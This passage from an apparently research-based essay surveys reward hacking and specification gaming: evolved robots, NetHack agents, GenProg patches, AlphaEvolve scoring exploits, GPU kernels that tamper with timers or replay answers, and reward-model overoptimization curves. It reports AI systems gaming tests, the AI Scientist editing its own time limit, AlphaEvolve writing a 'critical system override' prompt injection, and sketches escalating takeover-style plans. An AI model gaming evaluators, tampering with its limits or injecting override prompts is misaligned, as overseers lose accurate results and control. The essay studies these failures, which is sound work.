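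Even without an exploit, a search is more likely to find the kinds of solution that fill much of the search space. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved simple wheeled robots to drive toward a light. They expected the classic solution, in which the robot makes small corrections to its course, but many of the robots reached the light by spinning. Lehman and colleagues report that spinning designs filled an extremely large part of the search space, while the classic solution needed a delicate balance and filled a tiny part. Spinning also worked better at high speed.

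### What the same methods missed

These methods can also stop at a mild exploit and never find a more ambitious plan. To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, a player has to retrieve an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bring it to the surface. Agents win so rarely that they would learn nothing from a reward for winning alone, so designers usually reward the game's own score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed near the top of the dungeon and kept killing monsters.

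This is both another level 1 exploit and a failure of search. A genie that examined every plan would know how to win NetHack, even if it preferred to do something else. The agents never got close enough to the amulet for it to affect what they learned.

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play *Pokémon Red* and rewarded it for reaching screens unlike any it had already seen, to encourage it to explore. The agent left its first room but then stopped in the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly different screens. The rest of the game was full of new screens too, but the agent could earn reward immediately by staying where it was. When Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

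In both games, an easy exploit kept the agent from pursuing plans that took more work, whether harmful or not. This protection lasts only as long as the easy exploit is available. After the researchers stopped the hide-and-seek agents from running away, the agents found bugs in the simulator.

Martin Klissarov and colleagues (2024) wanted agents in NetHack to find a character called the Oracle, several levels down. They trained a reward model on a language model's judgements of what looked like progress, and used it to encourage the agent to explore. Their agent was credited with success 40% of the time, far more than they expected, without leaving the first level. It hunted and ate a monster called a yellow mold, which made its character hallucinate, so that other monsters changed appearance at every step. When one happened to look like the Oracle, the program that checked for success counted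 the task as done.

Earlier algorithms tested in the same environment had not found this level 2 exploit, although it was available to them. Klissarov and colleagues speculated that their method found rarer features of the game because it explored more deeply. The comparison supports the idea that stronger searches find more exploits, but the methods differed in several ways, so it wasn't a controlled test.

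Evolution can also sometimes get past intermediate versions that are worse than their predecessors. Richard Lenski and colleagues evolved small self-copying programs to see whether they would develop a function that tests whether two numbers are equal. The function appeared in about half of the populations, in programs that used between 17 and 43 instructions to perform it. In several cases, the ancestors of the successful programs had gone through harmful mutations, two of which cut fitness by half. This result doesn't show how wide a gap between useful versions evolution can cross.

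### Stories without a denominator

The two collections show that a search can find an exploit its designers missed without being exhaustive or training a very capable system. For example, a simple evolutionary method found a bug in the Atari game *Q\*bert* that raised the best reported score from about 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, didn't know about the bug.

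The collections can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many experiments they came from. Ninety submissions would represent one experiment in ten if the people on the mailing lists had run 900, but one in 10,000 if they had run 900,000. The collections also leave out experiments that went as planned, because the organizers asked for surprises and then picked the best ones. Dharna and colleagues asked especially for behaviour that might seem unsafe.

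Other biases cause exploits to be underreported. Lehman and colleagues say that researchers usually publish only the final, successful version of an experiment, and that many consider surprises too subjective or irrelevant to report. Some exploits also go unnoticed. The StarCraft agents looked successful until someone watched them play. Exploits are therefore probably more common than ordinary papers suggest, but less common than a collection of exploits suggests. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often their systems surprise them. This would help, but it would still count surprises rather than exploits per run.

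The radio case shows why the total number of runs matters. *AI Finds A Way* retells it but leaves out the ten runs that produced the intended oscillator using the same circuit board and the same flawed score. Dharna and colleagues conclude that if a system can achieve its goal by reaching outside its sandbox, it will. The ten oscillators and the earlier NetHack algorithms both count against such a strong claim.

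Most of the accounts are also at the bottom of the scale, at level 1 or 2, and a few are level 3. The closest to level 4 is about the AI Scientist, which uses language models to do machine learning research. When one of its experiments ran past a two-hour limit, it edited the code to allow four hours. Neither collection has a level 5 case. But this absence is weak evidence too, since most of these systems could do little more than steer a boat, set some switches or move a simulated body. They had no way to express a plan to gain large-scale power, let alone carry one out.

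### Narrowness or scheming

One case looks more like scheming than the others, although the programs involved were far too simple to scheme. Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs adapt to frequent mutations, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs.

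Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Certain tasks sped up a program's copying, and the programs evolved to perform these tasks only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could still gain from the tasks afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

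This is level 3, because the programs defeated the test meant to control them. Their behaviour resembles that of Carlsmith's schemers, which act well in training to gain power later, but these programs had no plan. The test deleted fast copiers that showed their speed and left those that didn't. Behaviour that looks deceptive is therefore weak evidence of an intention to deceive, although it can defeat a safety test just as well without one.

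Most of the other cases can also be explained by the systems' narrowness. The system steering the boat had no concept of a race. A reinforcement learning controller for a fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose, which put a lot of strain on the machine. Engineers would have avoided those coils because they knew the risk, but the controller had no knowledge of it. The researchers removed the coils from its available actions and retrained it. If this explanation is right, a system that understood what people wanted would make fewer such mistakes.

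Dharna and colleagues reply that the pattern recurs across very different methods. In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to move quickly over land, and some became tall, stiff towers that fell over. Reinforcement learning later produced very similar body designs. An evolutionary search for ways for a six-legged robot to walk found one in which it turned upside down and walked on its elbows, with no foot touching the ground. A reinforcement learning method later taught a simulated humanoid to slide on its hips, with almost no foot contact. Searches that repair programs or look for mathematical constructions have also exploited their scoring code.

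The recurrence of these exploits across algorithms is good evidence that the problem lies in the scores and environments, so replacing one algorithm with another is unlikely to remove it. But narrow searches can produce the same recurrence. Two searches with no information about walking can both find that falling over is an easy way to move fast. That result doesn't show what a system would do if it understood that its designers wanted it to walk.

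Dharna and colleagues also argue that human knowledge doesn't solve the problem, but their evidence for this is more mixed. OpenAI researchers trained a model on a vast number of videos of people playing *Minecraft*, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. The model found a glitch that made an item appear in its inventory without the materials to craft it. The reward function counted the item, but the model couldn't use it to make anything else, so it never learned to make better tools. A version with extra training on the first few minutes of human games didn't get stuck this way. The researchers' explanation was that the extra training had already made this version likely to craft items properly, so it reached the larger rewards that came from using them.

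In nearly all the cases from evolution and reinforcement learning, the search found an exploit by trial and error, and selection or reward then made it common. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument depends on systems that can work out an exploit before any reward has favoured it, and neither the boat case nor the StarCraft case could test that. The AI Scientist's edit to its time limit is a closer test, because a language model wrote it in response to an obstacle, without thousands of rewarded attempts at extending time limits.

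## Audits of machine-written programs and mathematical constructions

Searches that write computer code are easier to audit than the experiments behind the stories about boats and evolved circuits. Each solution is a file that anyone can rerun. When researchers publish every solution their system accepted, others can count how many perform the intended task.

### Repairing programs by deleting parts of them

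In 2012 the developers of GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolutionary search, reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. GenProg starts with a faulty program and a suite of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It makes random changes to the code, such as deleting a statement or copying one in from elsewhere, and scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. It breeds from the best variants until one passes every test.

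A repair, or patch, that passes every test can still be wrong. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked the published patches of GenProg and two related systems. They called a patch plausible if the repaired program gave the right output on every test, and correct if it removed the bug.

| System | Patches checked | Plausible | Correct | Plausible patches that only delete something |
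|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's five correct patches covered just two of the 105 bugs.

Most of the 414 patches failed tests that they had supposedly passed, because the testing software was faulty. For libtiff, a library that handles image files, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error. For PHP, a programming language, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the same copy of PHP that GenProg was modifying. A patch that broke PHP badly enough could crash the script, and the testing software counted the crash as a pass because it ignored the part of the result that recorded crashes. This is level 3, interference with the evaluator, even though the search made random changes to PHP and had no information about how the tests worked.

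The plausible patches passed for a simpler reason, often because the failing test was the only one that used the faulty feature, so removing the feature also removed the failure. One libtiff patch deleted a safety check and reopened a security hole that could let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress files. Human programmers can manage with tests that cover little because they know what the program is for, but GenProg had only the tests to guide it.

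Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It forces a branch of the code to go one way, makes a function return early, or deletes a statement. For each bug it works through a fixed list of candidates, which had about 700 to 1,700 entries for the bugs it patched. Kali found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. Kali comes closer to exhaustive search than almost any other system in this literature, but its worst plans are no more ambitious than GenProg's because every candidate on its list removes functionality.

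The auditors also repaired the testing software, added tests that exposed the bad patches, and reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong. It produced 13 new patches, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg's search space contained few correct patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) notes that the correct patches newer systems found for these bugs lie outside that space. The scoring also gave little guidance, because most of the bugs caused only one test to fail, so a half-finished repair got no credit. RSRepair, which tries changes at random, reportedly found patches faster than GenProg.

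GenProg could rarely reach a real repair, and 95% of its plausible patches were wrong. This resembles the earlier example of one-hour parcel delivery, where good plans almost never worked, so most plans that worked were bad.

### Patches by language models

Developers now use language models rather than GenProg to repair code, and they often evaluate these models on SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from open-source projects. A patch succeeds if it passes the project's own tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes two audits of such patches. In the first, researchers read 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but passed the tests. The second covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a later version, and found that an average of 7.8% of the plausible patches were wrong.

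These rates are far below GenProg's 95%. The bugs and tests were different, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the improvement came from the language models. In the first audit, about a third of the problem reports also contained the complete solution, which made the task easier. But the models' prior probably explains a good deal of the improvement. A model that has learned from human repairs tends to propose changes that a person might make, whereas GenProg deleted safety checks as readily as it corrected them. The remaining wrong patches may mostly be ordinary mistakes, because both audits counted all wrong patches, including those that didn't take advantage of a weak test.

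METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, applied a stricter standard than passing tests by asking maintainers whether they would accept the code. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions and still found that they would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. That figure isn't an error rate, because maintainers can reject working code for other reasons, such as poor style. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

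Tests can also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that project tests are sometimes too strict because their writers wanted to check one particular change and didn't allow for other valid solutions. A search scored by such a test is rewarded for copying the expected patch even when a better one exists.

### Evolution with a language model inside

AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, combines GenProg's kind of search with a language model's prior. It gives some of the better programs to a language model, which writes altered versions for the next round of scoring. These rewrites replace random changes to the code. In the usual setup for mathematics, each program is itself a small search that might get 100 seconds to improve on the best construction so far. One slow request to the language model can therefore lead to tests of millions of candidates.

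Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known result on 23, equalled it on 36 and fell short of it on the other eight, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

The researchers also report a "cheating phenomenon". One of them, the mathematician Terence Tao, wrote in *math discovery at scale* that AlphaEvolve was "extremely good at locating 'exploits'" in the code that scored its answers. The first problem they tried asked for a function that made a certain integral as large as possible. A computer usually estimates an integral from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing functions so irregular that the estimate was far too high, giving scores that no function could actually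 achieve. The researchers would now allow only functions made of flat steps of equal width, an approach that worked on several related problems.

Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can have when a given share of its pairs of points are connected. AlphaEvolve had to submit 100 networks. The scoring code plotted each one as a dot on a graph, joined the dots with straight lines, and rewarded a small area underneath. The curve of true minimums bulges upward between certain dots, so a straight line there passes below what any real network can achieve. AlphaEvolve spaced its dots to cut off as much of the bulge as possible, and it scored better than any correct answer could. When the researchers replaced the straight lines with a bound that holds for every network, the search converged on the correct curve.

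They caught that exploit because another mathematician had already proved what the best answer was. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the record could be an exploit or a discovery, and someone would have to check the construction by hand or with a stricter program to tell which.

Tao describes a third case, a search for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others. The first version of the scoring code treated distances as equal if they agreed to many decimal places. AlphaEvolve put many corners in almost the same spot, which made their distances indistinguishable. The published version divides the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together makes the score worse. Under that rule, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner was equally far from three others, but it never found one with four.

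The moving sofa problem asks for the largest flat shape that can pass around a right-angled corner in a corridor. The researchers anticipated a loophole and wrote the scoring code to close it. AlphaEvolve proposed a path as a list of positions, and checking the sofa only at those positions would have let it cut through the wall in between, so the code counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve came within 0.02% of the best possible sofa. In a three-dimensional version, it found a shape with a volume of at least 1.81, compared with about 1.77 for the better of two earlier candidates.

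The same search produced nonsense or a record-setting result, depending on how the researchers scored it. Tightening the score took considerable human work and sometimes made each check slower, because exact arithmetic takes longer than rounded arithmetic. Georgiev and colleagues list all 67 problems, including the failures, which is much better than a collection of surprising cases, but they don't report what share of runs produced exploits.

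### The three guards

Most of these exploits are level 2 and need no understanding of the evaluator. One experiment in the same paper is harder to explain without such understanding. It used a logic puzzle with three doors hiding prizes of $0, $100 and $110, and three guards: an angel who always tells the truth, a devil who always lies, and a gatekeeper who tells the truth only about the prize behind the first door. A player may ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. AlphaEvolve had to write a program that asked the questions, and cheap language models played the guards.

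AlphaEvolve soon found questions that guarantee $110 if the guards follow their rules. But the program earned only $83 on average, because the cheap models mishandled questions of the form "If I asked you whether …, would you say yes?" Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve's language model then proposed to "attack the framework of the simulation itself" with a prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into abandoning its instructions. One version asked the guard to answer as the angel would and earned $98. Another invented a system error and earned $103. The final version announced a "critical system override" that made every guard tell the truth, and earned the full $110 every time.

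This last program would fail against real guards, since a devil has no override. The exploit is level 2, or close to level 3 if the guards count as part of the scoring. Both things that make a rare plan reachable were present. Each trick scored a little higher than the previous one, so the search could reach the exploit in small steps. The language model had also learned about prompt injection in training, and it wrote down the idea before any reward had favoured it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect capable planners to work out exploits in this way. However, the model turned to deception only after honest questions had stopped improving the score, and it was working inside a search that kept whatever scored higher.

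### Fast programs that skipped the work

In February 2025 Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that carry out calculations on graphics chips (GPUs). Sakana reported that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary code written with PyTorch, a machine learning library. Outsiders could not reproduce the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" and had in some cases avoided the correctness check.

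*Kevin* (2025) describes how a flaw of this kind can arise in KernelBench, a public benchmark for GPU code. The benchmark first ran a trusted program to get the right answer and then ran the kernel being tested. The kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the result would then pass, because the trusted program had filled in the rest.

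Sakana's researchers later published a stricter test. According to *Kernel Contracts* (2026), they showed that kernels could pass KernelBench with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, for example by storing the answers to particular inputs. Once they left out the flawed tasks, the average speed-up over 200 tasks fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times.

A larger audit provides a rate. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) had AI agents write GPU code and checked all their submissions for exploits, using tests during the run and a language model that read the code. It rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%. The four most common exploits made up nearly all of them:

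| Exploit | Share of all submissions | Approximate level |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating less precisely than the task required, then converting the result | 6.4% | 1 |
| Replacing the function that measures running time | 3.3% | 3 |
| Moving work to a queue that the timer didn't record | 2.5% | 2 |
| Saving correct answers during the correctness check and replaying them during the speed test | 1.6% | 2 |

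Rewriting the clock clearly interferes with the evaluator, and about one submission in 30 did it. This per-submission rate comes from a setting where agents kept trying to make code faster, so it is weak evidence of how often the same models would cheat on other work. The checks could also have missed exploits or flagged legitimate code.

Better tests can remove most exploits before reviewers count them. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests with different kinds of input and corrected the speed that kernels had to beat. Two language models then reviewed the 453 fast kernels that survived. Both flagged the same six, and four of those (0.9% of the 453) were genuine exploits. The hidden tests had already eliminated the more obvious cases, so this low rate doesn't mean that the agents cheated less than those in SOL-ExecBench. The remaining exploits relied on the benchmark's fixed settings,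 such as input sizes, which the new tests left unchanged. *KernelAudit* (2026) argues that checking a kernel's output can't settle whether it did the work in the required way.

Some exploits turn up even when nobody is searching for high scores. KernelBench accepts an answer if each number is within a fixed distance of the correct one, 0.0001 for ordinary precision. If all the correct numbers are smaller than that, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) found two kernels that passed this way without doing the calculation. The language model had written them in ordinary sampling, with no training or selection that favoured them. Since such kernels already appear in a modest sample, reinforcement learning with this benchmark as the reward could soon make them common.

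### A counterexample that brute force would miss

These exploits were fairly easy to find. Truly extreme plans may be rarer, but recent mathematics gives a reason to doubt that they are too rare for any real search procedure to find. In November 2025, Tao reported that AlphaEvolve had not disproved any major open conjecture. Eight months later, another AI system helped disprove one of the best-known conjectures in algebraic geometry.

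The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use only polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, two points close enough together never land on the same spot. The conjecture was that in this case no two points land on the same spot, however far apart, so another polynomial map can undo the first.

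On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions in a casual post on X, which Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes. Alpöge credited the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with work that led to the map. It sends (x, y, z) to the three numbers

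(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),

2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with a little algebra. For the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) also verified the map with the proof checker Isabelle in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

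The map is easy to check, but in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Tao judged that brute force was highly unlikely to find such a map. He points out that for formulas of this size, the determinant could have more than a thousand terms that vary from point to point, all of which must cancel. Each formula has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Even if every coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

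Tao also explains why the map is less surprising than it looks. Multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of the three could be the linear expression, so three different pairs give the same cubic. The counterexample needs pairs like these, which give the same result but are too far apart for a small change to turn one into another. The problem must then be reduced to three dimensions, and Tao shows a way of doing this that happens to work. Mathematicians worked out this explanation afterwards, and it doesn't reveal how Fable reached the map. But it shows that a solution can be extremely rare among lists of coefficients and much less rare among the ideas that a trained mathematician would try.

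As with the five-step database edit, the odds of finding a solution depend on how the search proposes candidates, and even a hint can change them. In one AlphaEvolve experiment, the search stalled until the researchers told it how small a certain construction could be. They didn't say how to build one, but the search improved at once and eventually reached that size. So anyone who argues that a search is unlikely to find a dangerous plan has to show that the plan is rare among those a capable model would propose.

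A system that can refute the Jacobian conjecture may still be unable to find a way to take over a country. The mathematicians knew exactly what they wanted, and a computer could test any candidate in moments. A wrong candidate did no harm. The test accepted only real counterexamples, so a stronger search could only help. If the parcel company's program were looking for a way to seize the region's ports, it would have no formula for checking whether a plan works. It would have to predict how dockworkers, police and rival firms would react, and one failed attempt might prevent it from trying again.

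People also asked for the counterexample. Finding it is evidence of what a model can find on request, but nobody wants an extreme plan, and a model able to find one may never search for it. A famous success also doesn't show how many other conjectures the same model tried and failed to settle.

Some risky plans resemble the mathematics more than others because they are easier to test. A program can tell whether a password opens the tracking database, and it can often rehearse a break-in on a copy of the software, where failures do little harm and nobody notices them. Strong search may therefore be able to find plans at level 4 well before plans at level 5, which depend on how people respond.

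## Experiments that turn search strength up or down

The cases from games, evolution and program search differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of search strength. A better test keeps the proxy fixed, varies how strongly the search optimizes it, and measures how well the results match what people wanted at each setting. Four well-known experiments from 2019 to 2022 come close to this design. Their systems were small by current standards, but later researchers have revisited all four questions.

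### Translations with nothing in them

A neural translation model gives a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. It works one word at a time, so a translation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words and of an end-of-sentence marker. This probability is a proxy for translation quality, which is what people want. With a vocabulary of 32,000 words and word pieces, there are more possible translations of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe. Translation software therefore uses beam search, which builds translations from left to right and keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step.

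*On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) presents a method for finding the single most probable translation. Each added word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the probability only falls as the translation grows. The program starts with the result of a beam search and abandons any unfinished translation whose probability falls below that of the best complete one so far. This skips nearly all the possible translations but gives the same answer as checking every one.

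They translated 2,169 English news sentences into German and measured quality by BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations.

| Search | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best next word each time | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search keeping 10 versions | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

The most probable translation was empty except for the end marker for more than half the sentences, and for almost all sentences longer than 40 word pieces. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that quality peaked when the beam kept ten versions, and that wider beams produced translations that were too short.

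Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, explain how an empty translation can score higher than a correct one. In their German-to-English model, each word of a correct translation had an average log-probability of about −0.51, so a 20-word translation would score −10.2. The empty translation scored higher, at −9.41, although its probability was only about one in 12,000. Part of the cause was label smoothing, a common training technique that makes a model less confident about each word. Without it, the 20-word translation would score higher, at −8.0 compared with −8.94 for the empty one. The models also used the same end marker for sentences of every length, so the marker kept a little probability even at the start of a translation. When Shi and colleagues gave each length its own marker, the share of empty translations fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

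The empty translation is only one step long, but that step is less likely than ordinary first words, so a narrow beam drops it immediately. Shi and colleagues used a beam of 512, which can keep the empty translation until the longer ones become less probable than it. Anyone who tested the model only with a narrow beam would have thought its probabilities were a decent guide to quality. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that ordinary neural translation needs "just the right amount of beam search errors".

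*MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfectly trained model can have this flaw. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ good abstracts for a scientific paper, all equally likely, and one training example in a trillion is faulty, drawn evenly from ten faulty texts. A model that learns these frequencies perfectly gives each faulty text a probability of 10⁻¹³ and each good abstract only about 10⁻³⁰, because the probability of a good abstract is divided among so many versions. Exact search will therefore always return a faulty text, while sampling will return one about once in a trillion tries.

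Yoshida and colleagues also found the flaw in larger models. The most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the prompts they gave to LLaMA-7B, a general language model. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for two versions trained further on complete answers. According to the account of earlier work in *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), samples from translation models don't have these faults to the same degree.

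Exact search does much better once short translations are ruled out. When Stahlberg and Byrne gave exact search the length of the human translation, it scored 37.9 on the sentences it could finish in time, compared with 37.0 for beam search without this information. When they instead divided the model's score for each translation by its length, exact search reached 36.4. The problem hardly arises in some tasks. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) studied models that produce the right form of a word, such as a past tense, and found that the empty string was almost never the most probable answer.

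*Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs* (2025) adjusted a language model so that its probabilities tracked translation quality more closely. Before the adjustment, beam search gave worse translations than picking the best of ten samples. Afterwards, it was competitive with best-of-n sampling and took dozens of times less computation. But researchers still keep beams narrow. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026) tested only widths from one to seven because of the earlier results, and found that the best width varied a lot between languages.

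### Sudden changes in reinforcement learning

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt strengthened reinforcement learning agents by giving them larger networks, longer training, finer control over their actions or better observations. They wrote nine flawed reward functions for four kinds of simulated task. With five of these functions, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

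One of the sudden cases involves cars joining a busy highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and they drive as fast as they can but slow down when they get too close to the car ahead. The agent controls the rest. It receives the position and speed of each of its cars and of the cars directly in front and behind, and chooses how hard to accelerate or brake. The designers want short journeys and little acceleration, but the proxy replaces short journeys with a high average speed.

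Small networks learned to merge, which slightly slowed the traffic on the highway. Above a certain size, networks learned to stop on the ramp and never merge. Stopping can raise the proxy, which is average speed. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and two on the ramp. If merging slows all 20 cars to 15 metres per second, the average is 15. If the two cars stop and the others travel at 20, the average is 18, although the people on the ramp never complete their journeys. This is a level 1 exploit, since stopping is a legal move.

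Stopping is also so simple that a small network could probably represent it. The larger networks may have found it because they trained more effectively, so network size is only a rough measure of search strength. The sample was small too, with Pan and colleagues clearly classifying 23 policies for this task, seven as problematic. This was the only proxy they tested that was negatively correlated with the true reward. In other cases the true reward fell even though it and the proxy were positively correlated, so a designer who checked the correlation would have been reassured.

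Other kinds of strength had similar effects. In a traffic task, finer control over acceleration left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Atari game *Riverraid*, where the player flies a plane, longer training at first raised both rewards, then raised the proxy while lowering the true reward. But greater strength helped in another version of the game, where the proxy rewarded surviving while shooting as little as possible and the true reward was the number of points collected. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected more points. Some agents still found a level 2 exploit, a bug that held the plane still at the start while the game went on.

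Sudden changes also occur in language models. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a threshold in model size for reward hacking on coding tasks. Visible hacking appeared only in models that also had a measurable grasp of what the flawed evaluator would accept.

Besides size, a scarcity of ordinary rewards can also push a search toward an exploit. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), small language models solved coding problems correctly for a while, then returned to hacking the reward. With easier problems, one of two models never returned to hacking, although the other still did. The researchers then limited how many correct solutions could count toward each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, both models returned to hacking sooner. This supports the prediction that systems use forbidden methods more often when ordinary ones fail,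 although here ordinary rewards became scarcer while search strength stayed the same.

### Fitted curves for learned reward models

A learned reward model can have many small flaws, unlike the average-speed proxy, which has one large, easily described flaw. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a search optimizes harder against such a model. Because human judgements are expensive, they replaced the human judge with a reward model with six billion parameters, whose score they called the gold score. They used this model's choices between pairs of answers to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then used either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning to raise the proxy score of a language model's answers, and tracked how the gold score changed.

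Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, the measure of how far a search has moved a model's outputs. Let R be the gain in gold score over the starting model. The curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and between proxy models. In the best-of-n formula, α is the rate at which the gold score first rises as the model moves away from its starting point, and β determines how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Since βd² grows faster than αd, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. In the reinforcement learning formula, the logarithm makes the loss grow more slowly. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't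 be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain from best-of-n peaks at d = 2, after about 150 draws, and falls to zero at d = 4, after about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimization, and more training data also helped. Language models with 1.2 billion and six billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same distance, though the larger one gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with. This counts against the idea that a more capable model automatically exploits its evaluator more, but Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes. They also warned that the curves may not hold for models that can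 deliberately manipulate the evaluator, which theirs could not do.

One of their test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100 answers, it was a sentence about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the sponge's. This suggests that the gold model's scores are flawed too. The curves show how far a small model departs from a larger one, which may differ from how far it departs from people.

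*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarizes the evidence on model size and notes that, with these methods, a model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimized less than one with 1 billion.

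Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimization a given amount of data can support. They prove that, in a simplified model,

gain in true reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here σ is the spread of true reward among possible answers, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of all possible answers relevant to a particular prompt. While K is the smaller of the two terms, the search limits improvement, so a stronger one can help. Once K exceeds the other term, the data can't support further improvement, and more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

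The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and took the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak gold score closely followed √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This quantity rises by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but in either case very large increases in data allow only a little more useful search.

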